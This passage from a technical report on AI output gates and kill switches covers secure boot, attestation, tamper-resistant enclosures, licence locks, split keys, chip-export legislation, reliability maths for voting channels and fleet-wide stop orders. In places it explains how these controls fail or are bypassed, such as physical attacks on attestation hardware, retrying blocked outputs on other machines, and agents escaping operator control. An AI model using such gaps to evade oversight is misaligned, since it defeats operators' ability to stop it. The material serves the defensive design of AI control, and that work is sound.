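Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its basic functions. A remote intruder who can replace the gate's firmware controls the gate, so most designs start with *secure boot*, which lets a device run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed:

1. The manufacturer builds a public key permanently into the chip and keeps the matching private key.
2. When the chip powers on, a small program in unchangeable memory checks the signature on the firmware.
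3. The program also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum in protected memory, which can only rise.
4. If either check fails, the device does not start. An output gate should then stay closed.

The version check is called *rollback protection*. Without it, an intruder could install an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a genuine signature.

A signature on firmware, like one on a model's output, shows only who approved it. An intruder who exploits a bug while the firmware is running doesn't need to change the stored copy, and an insider with the private key can sign anything. Someone with physical access to the chip can also try to disturb it electrically to make the signature check give the wrong result. Chip designers counter this by running the check several times and adding circuits that detect the disturbance.

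### Attestation

Secure boot controls which software a device runs, and *attestation* lets someone else check which software that is. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, adds a nonce from the person checking so that nobody can replay an old report, and signs both with a private key that the software cannot read.

Attestation can prevent a modified gate from approving output if the operator makes the approval keys depend on it. For example, the key server could give an approval key only to a gate that has just attested to the right software. If an intruder installed a modified gate, the sender would reject its approvals. Without some such link, Petrie and Aarne explain, attestation makes it harder to lie about which software ran but does not stop the owner from running something else.

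The report also identifies only which software is running. If the approved version has a flaw, every machine running it will still pass attestation.

Attestation depends on the private key staying inside the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access defeated widely used protected-execution hardware, processor features meant to keep a program's data and keys secret even from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed these features to resist such physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had noted earlier that Nvidia did not claim its own version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Attestation is therefore still useful to an operator whose machines are in a guarded room, but it is weak evidence about chips in a rival's building unless something else protects the hardware.

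### Separate cores and verified software

Guillotine gives the gate separate cores and memory, so an intruder on the model's side can't directly read or change it. But the gate still has to read requests from that side, and a mistake in the code that reads them can let an intruder in. Other components may also connect the two sides. For example, if the server's management controller can rewrite the gate's firmware, someone who takes over the controller can change the gate despite the separate cores.

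The builder can reduce the first risk by proving the gate's code correct. The usual example is the seL4 kernel, which Mickens and colleagues cite. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as a formal specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The team estimated that it took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools, or about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a proof for a million lines of ordinary server software would take about 2,300 person-years.

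The original proof covered a single processor core and assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program on some processors. They also proved that the kernel can keep programs from reading or altering one another's data, but that proof doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

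The proof also assumes that devices cannot write to arbitrary memory by DMA. This matters a great deal on an AI server, because a GPU with that access could overwrite the kernel without executing any of the code that Klein's team verified. The builder has to restrict the devices with an IOMMU and trust that the IOMMU works.

seL4 could keep a gate's components apart, but its proof says nothing about the programs that run on it, such as a classifier. O'Gara and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to prove every component secure under all relevant conditions, and suggest concentrating on the most critical ones. In an output gate, those would be the code that verifies approvals and the code that copies approved bytes to the sender.

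### Enclosures that show or punish tampering

None of the software protections stops someone from drilling into the hardware. *Tamper-evident* enclosures let an inspector see afterwards that someone has opened them, while *tamper-responsive* ones react at once, for example by erasing keys.

Tamper evidence can be as simple as numbered seals and cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. It needs no battery and should be quicker to develop. Petrie and Aarne say people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being detected. The method relies on someone inspecting the seals and on the culprit having something to lose. It does little against an owner who breaks the rules openly or a thief who needs to open just one machine.

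A tamper-responsive enclosure typically has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a break changes the reading. The device can then erase its keys or permanently disable the accelerator. The sensors need power even when the machine is unplugged, so the enclosure needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also keeping chips powered during delivery, much as carriers keep some goods refrigerated.

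Another approach derives the secret key from small manufacturing differences in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those differences, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A designer would probably use both methods.

Heat is a particular problem for AI chips. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the enclosure. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker might use. Liquid can circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside, but this requires extra plumbing. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, so it may not apply easily to AI chips.

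Repairs are the other difficulty, because an enclosure that nobody may open would slowly fill with failed hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, with confirmed hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have an interruption about every 26 days, though not every interruption means replacing a part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators from the start.

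False alarms are expensive when the tamper response destroys hardware. If each of 10,000 enclosures misfired once in a hundred years on average, the operator would lose about two a week. A false alarm that only erases keys does less damage, because the operator can inspect the machine and load new ones.

The strongest enclosures on sale protect devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

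In a data centre, guards and a rule that nobody works on a gate alone cover much of the risk from insiders, and seals make it easier to check for tampering afterwards. The operator can therefore reserve tamper-responsive hardware for the small module that stores the gate's keys, which produces little heat and rarely needs repair.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's design spreads thousands of licence-checking blocks across the chip, because an owner with a laboratory has time to study a single lock and remove it. An attacker usually has to defeat a computer's defences only once, but here the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the circuits the blocks control.

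Suppose someone can bypass one block with a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, and the attempts are independent. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 4.5\times10^{-5}$$

or about one chip in 22,000. Petrie makes each attempt riskier by placing the security transistors right next to those that do the useful work. The features on leading chips are also smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, though O'Gara and colleagues note that equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper.

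The calculation no longer holds if one flaw affects every block. A stolen licensing key or a weakness in the signature method would open all 10,000 at once. Petrie proposes mixing several designs, including some that should resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. In one of these, the block and the licensing authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. About 100 licences would expose up to half of the list, so the protection weakens as licences are issued. An attacker could also extract the secret bits from the block, which isn't a risk in the main design because it stores only public keys.

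This redundancy works for a lock because a thief can't use a chip if even one of its 10,000 blocks is broken. It doesn't work for an output gate, because a server leaks through a single open exit even if the other 9,999 are guarded.

### Splitting the keys

An insider with the right credentials can pass every check described so far, because the hardware accepts that person's orders as genuine. The main remedy is to divide the authority, as Guillotine does among its seven administrators. Under a *k-of-n* rule, $n$ people or organisations each hold a key, and the hardware carries out an order only if at least $k$ of them sign it.

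A thief then has to obtain $k$ keys. But if the holders lose $n-k+1$ keys, nobody can sign anything again. If signing requires three of five keys, a thief needs three, and losing three makes signing impossible. If it requires four of five, a thief needs four, but losing two makes signing impossible. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places, although this creates more copies for a thief to look for. He also proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all.

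Requiring several signatures adds little protection if every key holder signs whatever the same engineer sends. For a firmware update, each key holder should build the program from its source code on a separate computer and sign only if the hashes match, and at least one of them also has to read the changes to the code.

### The update dilemma

Nearly all complex software has bugs, and the gate's owner will want to fix them. But anyone who can get an update accepted can rewrite the gate's rules or add a hidden way around them. A gate that accepts no updates is safe from this, but it keeps its bugs for as long as it is in service.

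Petrie and Aarne would allow an update when k of n voters approve it, with a lower threshold for small changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range, and a higher one for replacing the whole system. An update could also change who votes and how many votes are needed. Such an update should presumably have the highest threshold, since a group that wins one such vote could exclude everyone else from later ones.

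High thresholds delay urgent repairs. Rollback protection also complicates them, because it stops a gate that has moved to a faulty new version from going back to the old one. The signers have to approve the old code again under a higher version number, and should prepare for this in advance.

An operator that wants a secure gate will willingly install a security fix, but a hostile owner may prefer to keep the vulnerable firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each usage licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware eventually stops working. If licences last three months, the owner can delay an update for up to three months. Isolated sites could receive licences through a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

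Owners have the opposite worry, that the people who approve updates will tighten the rules after the sale. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback version that slows the chip somewhat but that no later vote can remove. If researchers found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation. Protecting owners from abusive updates therefore conflicts with being able to fix every flaw, and the builder has to decide how much of each to give up.

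It is sensible to make the parts of an output gate that change least permanent. The circuits that limit total output volume and reject unsigned output are small enough to test thoroughly, and could be built to accept no updates. Classifiers and lists of permitted destinations need regular changes, so they would remain updatable. A malicious update could then make a classifier approve harmful text, but it could not raise the volume limit.

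Replacing the hardware is a slow way to update it. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, and argue that each new generation can fix known flaws and force attackers to start again. Replacement helps less where old chips remain useful, as they do for running models.

### Who else can turn off your chip?

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. A *backdoor* is a hidden way around a system's normal protections. Reber argued that a switch built into a chip is a single point of failure, that anyone who discovers how to use it could abuse it, and that the owner cannot remove it. By contrast, he said, the feature that erases a lost phone is optional software that the user controls.

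The statement came days after China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. An account linked to Chinese state television later claimed that the H20 could allow remote shutdown.

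Suspicion of this kind extends beyond China. In *'Kill switch'*, an Indian newspaper column, Sharma (2026) worries that export rules could force a chipmaker to turn off the chips in another country's active defence system. He also writes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling customers' chips over an export violation. The fear is about what a future government might order, which is hard for any company to disprove.

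Reber's statement and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for telephones in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on hardware mechanisms, take it as a warning. They also accept that an agency with power over many AI chips could abuse that power, and would attract attackers even if it did not.

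Researchers who favour such mechanisms reply that the faults of the Clipper chip are avoidable:

- **Open designs.** Petrie and Aarne want to publish the design of the guarantee processor in their flexHEG proposal, so that people who distrust its makers can examine it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.
- **Shared control.** Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. If rival countries each held a key and the rule required all of them, neither could shut down the other's chips alone.
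- **No secret on the chip.** Petrie's main design stores only public keys, so taking a chip apart does not reveal how to issue or forge a licence.

These answers deal well with a secret master key, the version of a kill switch that best fits Reber's description, but they don't answer all of his objection. A flaw in the licence circuit or the loss of the signing keys could still stop millions of chips. Petrie's switch stops a chip when a licence fails to arrive, so if the voting rule requires every party to approve each licence, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing to sign. To protect owners from a hostile shutdown, the rule has to let a smaller group renew licences, but that makes it easier for allies to keep their own chips running against everyone else's wishes.

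Open designs help only if the finished chip matches the published one. If a saboteur has altered 1% of a batch, inspectors who take 300 chips apart have about a 5% chance of missing the sabotage, assuming they recognise any alteration they see. But Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against its design as an open research problem. O'Gara and colleagues add that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the security circuits but also harder for inspectors to find hidden changes.

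The dispute has little bearing on a gate that an operator buys and controls itself. Nvidia sells such a product, Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent. Selling it is consistent with Reber's position because the customer sets the rules. The customer still has to trust that Nvidia has kept no access for itself, just as it would have to trust the supplier of any other chip.

### The Chip Security Act

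The dispute has also reached the US Congress, in a bill against chip smuggling. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips be fitted with a location-verification mechanism before export. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved elsewhere, reached a different user or been tampered with.

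The bill does not prescribe a method. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a popular option is to have a server at a known place send the chip a message, which the chip answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

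where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so regulators would want to narrow the estimate using typical delays, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an unusually fast private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Measurements from many servers make this harder. The whole method also fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key to another chip in the permitted country, so it needs the same protection for keys as attestation does.

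Location verification can't stop a chip from working, but the 2025 text would also have the Commerce and Defense Departments study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. If the Commerce Department found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years. A licence lock would count as such a mechanism, so the bill could eventually lead to a kill switch for exported chips, even though it doesn't mention one.

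The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that even the location requirement would weaken the chips and the systems that depend on them. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the study to consider new vulnerabilities, lost performance and the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale. However, the study covers only the additional mechanisms, and the location requirement would take effect before the study was due. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have extended the 180 days to a year.

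In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put the Act in the final defence package with few changes, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century, before the Act could become law.

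Nvidia has also shifted its position on tracking. It belongs to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November 2026, it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its processors are. The software is therefore no longer optional for those customers, though it is still not a kill switch. How useful it is against smuggling will depend on how much each location report relies on keys inside the GPU rather than on software that a dishonest customer could alter.

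## Keeping the gate reliable across many machines

A gate can fail without being attacked if a switch sticks, a memory cell loses its contents, or an engineer mistypes an address in a rule. These faults are rare on a single machine, but a large AI company might run 100,000 gates, enough for them to happen every day.

### Two failures with opposite remedies

Safety engineers in oil, gas and chemical plants worry about two kinds of failure. In a *dangerous failure*, the safety system does not act when it should, so the gate stays open or the kill switch does nothing. In a *false stop*, the system acts when nothing is wrong.

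Simple fixes for gates that stick open tend to cause false stops, and vice versa. A gate that closes whenever it loses power, a signal or a self-test result will rarely be stuck open, but every loose cable will stop a server. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes false stops as a side effect of fail-safe design. An operator can reduce them by ignoring brief faults, waiting for a second alarm, or letting technicians bypass a troublesome gate, but each of these makes the gate more likely to be open when it should be closed.

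A dead-man's switch that waits slightly longer before stopping can cause far fewer false stops, but it also lets more output through. Suppose 100,000 accelerators sit in 12,500 servers, a console sends each server a heartbeat every second, and the network loses one message in a thousand at random. If each server stops after two missed messages in a row, a false stop happens somewhere in the fleet about every 80 seconds. If it waits for three, the interval grows to about 22 hours. During the extra second, the fleet generates 250 million tokens, assuming 20,000 tokens a second per server. Real networks also lose messages in bursts, so the true intervals between false stops would be shorter.

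False stops can cause lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*). Staff who have seen many false stops may also start to doubt the real ones.

### The chance that a gate fails to close

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives engineers a way to estimate dangerous failures. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains the method with simplified formulas that suit a kill switch well.

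The calculation concentrates on faults that stay hidden. If a self-test finds a fault and a technician repairs it within hours, the gate is out of action only briefly. A fault that the self-tests miss remains until somebody tests the whole gate or needs it. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of these hidden dangerous faults and $T$ the time between full tests. At a time $t$ after a test, the chance that the gate has already failed is about $\lambda t$. It rises from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next, so on average it is

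$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a gate develops one hidden fault per million hours, or one in 114 years, and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average chance of failing to close is 0.0044. In a fleet of 100,000 gates, about 440 would fail to close at any given moment, and the operator would not know which.

These rates are illustrative, because nobody appears to have published measured rates for an AI output gate or kill switch. Lundteigen uses the same rate in an example where self-tests find ten dangerous faults for every one they miss. If a gate closes each time its self-tests find such a fault, it has $10^{-5}$ false stops an hour, which adds up to one an hour across 100,000 gates.

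### Voting between channels

Builders can reduce both kinds of failure by giving each gate several *channels*, which are separate copies of the parts that decide and act. The effect on each kind depends on how many channels must agree before the gate closes.

If either of two channels can close the gate, it fails dangerously only when both have failed. The chance of that at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$ over the test interval. If two of three channels must agree to close the gate, any two failed channels disable it. Three pairs could fail, so the average is three times as large, or $(\lambda T)^2$. For the example rates, the two averages are 0.000026 and 0.000077.

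A single cause can also disable several channels at once, such as a power surge, a heatwave or a bug in firmware that they share. The simplest model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's faults are of this kind and disable all of them. This adds a term

$$\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

which is 0.0002 if $\beta$ is 5%, far more than the independent faults contribute in either design.

The table applies the model to a fleet of 100,000 gates. The false-stop figures assume that technicians repair a faulty channel within eight hours and that 5% of false alarms also have a shared cause.

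| Channels that must agree | Chance of failing to close, independent faults only | Same, with 5% shared causes | Gates in the fleet that would fail to close | False stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 440 | One an hour |
| Either of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 24 | Two an hour |
| Both of two | 0.0088 | 0.0085 | 850 | One every 20 hours |
| Two of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 29 | One every 20 hours |

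With two channels, letting either one close the gate removes most dangerous failures but doubles the false stops, and requiring both does the reverse. A majority vote among three channels produces fewer dangerous failures and fewer false stops than a single channel, but requires more hardware. When a self-test finds a fault in one of the three, the gate can keep running on the other two and let either of them close it until a technician replaces the faulty one.

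A spare that only waits to take over does not count as a second channel. Course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology explain that such a spare mainly improves uptime. The system switches to it only when the working unit detects its own fault, so a hidden fault leaves the gate open even though the spare works.

### Why a fourth channel hardly helps

If all faults were independent, a gate that any one of four channels can close would fail about once in a billion attempts. If 5% of faults come from causes the channels share, Lundteigen's figure for that design is 0.00022, or about once in 4,500 attempts, which is hardly better than with two channels. Once a gate has two channels, money is better spent on making them different from each other than on adding a third or fourth.

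The size of $\beta$ therefore matters, but it is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1% to 10%. Engineers often estimate it with a checklist that awards points for separate cables, separate enclosures and different technologies. For an AI gate, two channels from different manufacturers, with different firmware and separate power supplies, would score well, unlike two identical circuits on the same chip.

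Even this model may overstate the reliability of the two-of-three design, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Some causes disable only two, which is enough to defeat a majority vote. A Norwegian refinement called the PDS method therefore doubles the shared-cause term for two-of-three voting. In the example, this raises the number of gates that fail to close from 29 to about 51, still far below 440.

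Repairs can undo the benefit as well. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand consider a two-channel system whose repairs take a month. If technicians disconnect both channels to repair one, and the plant keeps running, repairs alone make the system unavailable 0.15% of the time, over 50 times as much as independent hidden faults do. If they disconnect only the broken channel, the figure falls to about 0.0007%. (The slides print 0.0037% because the worked example omits a factor from their formula.) An operator that cannot keep one channel working during a repair should stop the server until the repair is done.

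### A gate that works all day

A kill switch may go unused for years, but an output gate must allow or block every output the model produces. IEC 61508 rates a safety function by its chance of failing on demand if it is needed no more than once a year, and by its dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often.

At the example rate, a single-channel gate has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, so another gate in the fleet gets stuck open about every ten hours. If either of two channels can close the gate, this happens about once a week. With yearly tests, a stuck gate would stay open for six months on average, releasing everything its server produced.

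An output gate also has to respond differently from a kill switch when it detects a fault in itself. A kill switch with a known fault can often wait a few hours for repair because an emergency in that time is unlikely, but an output gate may have to block something within the next second. According to Lundteigen, engineers can leave detected faults out of the calculation for systems that may have to act at any moment only if each fault forces the system into its safe state. For an output gate, that means closing, or at least handing over to a working channel.

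Constant use lets the operator test an output gate often without interrupting anybody, by sending a harmless dummy message that the gate should block. If one daily test of this kind revealed every hidden fault, only about one gate in 100,000 would be stuck open at any moment.

But no test finds everything. Suppose the daily test reveals 90% of hidden faults and the rest remain until the operator replaces the gate after three years. The average chance that a gate has failed is then

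$$0.9\times\frac{\lambda\times 24}{2} + 0.1\times\frac{\lambda\times 26{,}280}{2} \approx 0.0013$$

or about 130 gates. Nearly all of that comes from the faults that the test cannot reveal. Testing every hour instead of every day would therefore hardly help, whereas a different kind of test might.

### Compared with the accelerators themselves

Accelerators break often, so gate faults that stop a machine matter only if they add noticeably to the interruptions operators already handle. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large American research computer with Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 chips. It projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the work requires, to cover for failed GPUs. For a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, that is 5,000 to 20,000 spares. A few hundred faulty gates would add little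 to that number, but a gate stuck open is harder to notice than a dead GPU because the server keeps working normally.

The study also found that the GPU's system processor, a recent addition to Nvidia's chips, was the most vulnerable hardware component. GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the GPU's other hardware. A gate inside the accelerator could be similarly vulnerable, since it would be another small management processor on the same chip. NVLink errors did not always make a user's job fail, which the study attributes to the link's ability to detect an error and resend the data. A gate could likewise repeat a failed self-test before it closes, provided that it holds all output in the meantime.

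The best-known interruption figures for large training runs are still Meta's from 2024 for Llama 3. The 54-day run on 16,000 H100s mentioned earlier had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 10,000 accelerators would stop about every five hours. If each accelerator had a single-channel gate with $10^{-5}$ false stops an hour, the gates would add a stop about every ten hours, and the job would run for a little over three hours between stops, on average.

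With hourly checkpoints, these extra stops would waste about half an hour in every ten hours, or 5% of the computing time, plus the time spent restarting. Petrie and Aarne include keeping false positives rare among the design goals for their flexHEG proposal, and 5% is well above the extra cost they thought buyers would normally accept. Two-of-three voting would reduce the stops to one every 200 hours and the waste to 0.25%.

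A chatbot service is much less sensitive to false stops. One an hour among 12,500 servers interrupts only a few hundred conversations. An operator might reasonably choose either-of-two voting for servers that answer users and pay for a third channel on the machines that train models.

Some faults, known as *silent data corruption*, produce a wrong result without any error message. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to such faults, or one every nine days, and Google expected them to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. These are only the cases that somebody noticed. Meta's figure is about 0.3 per million accelerator-hours, roughly a third of the hidden fault rate in the examples above.

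The worst case for a gate is a corrupted bit that turns "block" into "pass", so the verdict should never depend on a single bit. If the sender releases an output only with a valid signature over the output's hash, random corruption almost always makes the signature invalid, and the output is not released. This does not help if the corruption happens earlier, while a classifier is computing its score. To catch that, the gate would have to repeat the calculation on another chip, at least for outputs close to the threshold.

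### A stopped model can start again elsewhere

Operators of large services run many copies of a model and expect some to crash. A *load balancer* sends users' requests to copies that respond, and a *scheduler* assigns programs to machines. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, lets an operator set how many copies should run and replaces any that disappear.

When a kill switch stops a single server, cluster management software treats it as a crash. The scheduler loads the same model on a healthy machine, and the load balancer sends it the same requests, including the one that caused the alarm. Cutting a server's network connection can be worse. With its standard settings, Kubernetes waits about five minutes for the server to return and then starts a replacement, while the original copy may still be running on the disconnected server.

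A stop therefore has to reach the scheduler before it reaches the machines. One possible order is:

1. The operator bans the model version in the scheduler and sets the number of copies to zero.
2. The key server refuses any further request for the keys that decrypt that version's weights.
3. The console sends a signed stop order to every machine that might hold the weights, including spares and backup sites.
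4. Each gate closes and returns a signed confirmation.
5. The console compares the confirmations with its inventory, and the operator cuts the power or network of any machine that has not answered.

The last step depends on a complete inventory. If a team has fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a specific task), the new version has different weights and a different hash, so a ban on the original's hash won't block it. The inventory has to record which version each model was derived from.

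If an output gate blocks an answer and the server reports the block as a technical error, the load balancer may retry the request on another machine, where the model will probably word its answer differently. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of twenty attempts got through. The gate should report a refusal that the load balancer treats as final, and the service should count refusals across the whole fleet.

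### How fast an order spreads

A console that needs a millisecond to send each order takes 12.5 seconds to reach 12,500 servers. If each server instead passes the order to ten others, it reaches the whole fleet in five rounds, which takes a quarter of a second at 50 milliseconds a round. A signature prevents a compromised server from changing the order but not from discarding it, so the console should send it along more than one route.

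In many systems, each server instead checks for new instructions at intervals. If the interval is a minute, an order takes 30 seconds to arrive on average, and the example fleet could generate 7.5 billion tokens in that time.

Some servers will miss the order whichever method the operator chooses, because they are switched off or under repair. A server that comes back a week later with old instructions could start a banned model. Its gate should therefore stay closed at startup until the server has fetched the current list.

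Permissions that expire on their own work even on machines that no order can reach. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents login credentials that work only for a limited time. When the credentials expire, an agent that has escaped the operator's control loses access to databases and cloud services, though the model behind it may still be running.

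### Copies that belong to somebody else

None of this works on machines the operator does not control. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without a gate, and so can anyone who has stolen a closed one. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI also runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

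She is right about AI as a whole, but most emergencies would probably involve one model or one group of agents. The largest models need many accelerators, which limits where copies can run, and a company that has never released the weights may know every location. But each customer or partner that receives a copy needs its own gate and its own staff to respond to a stop order, and each added copy makes a complete stop less likely. If each of 20 partners has a 95% chance of acting within the hour, the chance that all of them do is 36%.

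Many organisations are not ready to stop even their own agents. A July 2026 Kiteworks report, cited by ITPro, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, had forecast 60%. The report is based on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals.

### One bad rule, sent everywhere

The estimate of 440 failed gates assumes that gates fail independently. If they do, the number on any day would nearly always be between 370 and 510. But a bug in software that every gate runs may disable no gates for years and then disable all 100,000 on the same day.

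On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks on Windows computers. One rule referred to a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

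Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage in December 2025 after its engineers used a kill switch to turn off a single filtering rule. They had never used the switch on a rule of that type, and a hidden bug made servers return errors instead of web pages. The change had spread across the network within seconds. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

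The usual precaution is to send a new rule to perhaps 1% of machines, wait an hour, and continue only if nothing unusual happens. A gate that receives a rule it cannot read should keep using the last one that worked rather than crash or open. Stop orders cannot wait an hour at each stage, so they need a separate channel from rules, which can be complicated and should spread slowly. A stop order can spread at once if it comes from a short, fixed list, such as "close" or "stop this version", that engineers have already tested on every type of machine.

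A fast channel will also spread a mistaken stop quickly. An operator could let automatic systems stop at most 1% of the fleet in ten minutes, or 125 servers in the example, and require several people to approve anything larger. This limits the damage from a false alarm, including the effect on the power grid. But an attack that has spread through the whole fleet would have more time to continue while people approve a larger stop. Exact evidence, such as forged signatures on many machines, might justify a higher limit.

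### When closing the gate does harm

For most services, the gate's safe state is closed, because a missing answer rarely hurts anyone. This is less clear when a hospital, a power company or an emergency call centre relies on the model. The Indian Express (2026) notes that systems such as power grids and finance are closely connected, so an abrupt AI shutdown could disrupt daily life and might make cyberattacks easier.

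Some industrial machinery has no single state that is safe in every situation. NTNU's course notes advise engineers to choose the state that is safe in the most critical situation. Applying this advice to AI requires knowing what each output does. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check new prescriptions against a patient's other medicines. If the gate closes, prescriptions wait or go unchecked. If it stays open while an intruder controls the model, the model could approve a fatal combination, and staff who trust it may not double-check. Closing the gate is better here as long as somebody else can check the prescriptions.

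Letting the gate fail open for hospitals alone would be a poor compromise, because an attacker would only need to obtain a hospital's login and then break the gate. A restricted mode would be safer. If the classifier fails, the gate can still apply its exact checks and release answers of a fixed form, such as "no known interaction" or "ask a pharmacist", while blocking free text. These answers could still be wrong, so this mode suits a broken classifier but not a model that somebody has tampered with.

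For that case the hospital needs a fallback that does not use the model, such as a conventional database of drug interactions or a pharmacist with a reference book. Either would be slower or less thorough than the model, but the fallback only has to cover the decisions that cannot wait.

A good fallback also changes when it makes sense to stop. Suppose a false stop costs $C_f$ and failing to stop a real attack costs $C_d$. If the chance that an alarm is real is $p$, stopping has the lower expected cost when

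$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_d}$$

If a false stop costs $1 million and a missed attack costs $99 million, the operator should stop once the chance of an attack reaches 1%. If a fallback reduces the cost of a false stop to $100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The operator can then stop earlier, on much weaker evidence. The losses are hard to estimate, especially when they include patients' lives and fall on people other than the operator.

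A second AI model can serve as the fallback for less critical work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that organisations should line up alternative models and avoid unnecessary dependence on one supplier. Like a gate's channels, the models have to be independent in practice. If both run in the same data centre, or behind gates with the same firmware, one fault can stop both.

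The alternative also needs spare capacity. If a supplier with 60% of the market stopped its model and all its customers moved to the others, the remaining suppliers would have to handle two and a half times their normal traffic, and many of those customers would find the alternative overloaded. A hospital should either reserve capacity or rely on something it runs itself, and its staff should practise the change while the main model is still working.

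## Testing the gate, and what laws would require

Practising the switch to a fallback shows whether staff are ready, but not whether the gate closes when it should, how long it takes to close, or whether data can still get out another way. No acceptance standard for AI output gates appears to exist yet, so the procedure below adapts methods for testing firewalls and industrial safety systems.

### Seven tests, in order

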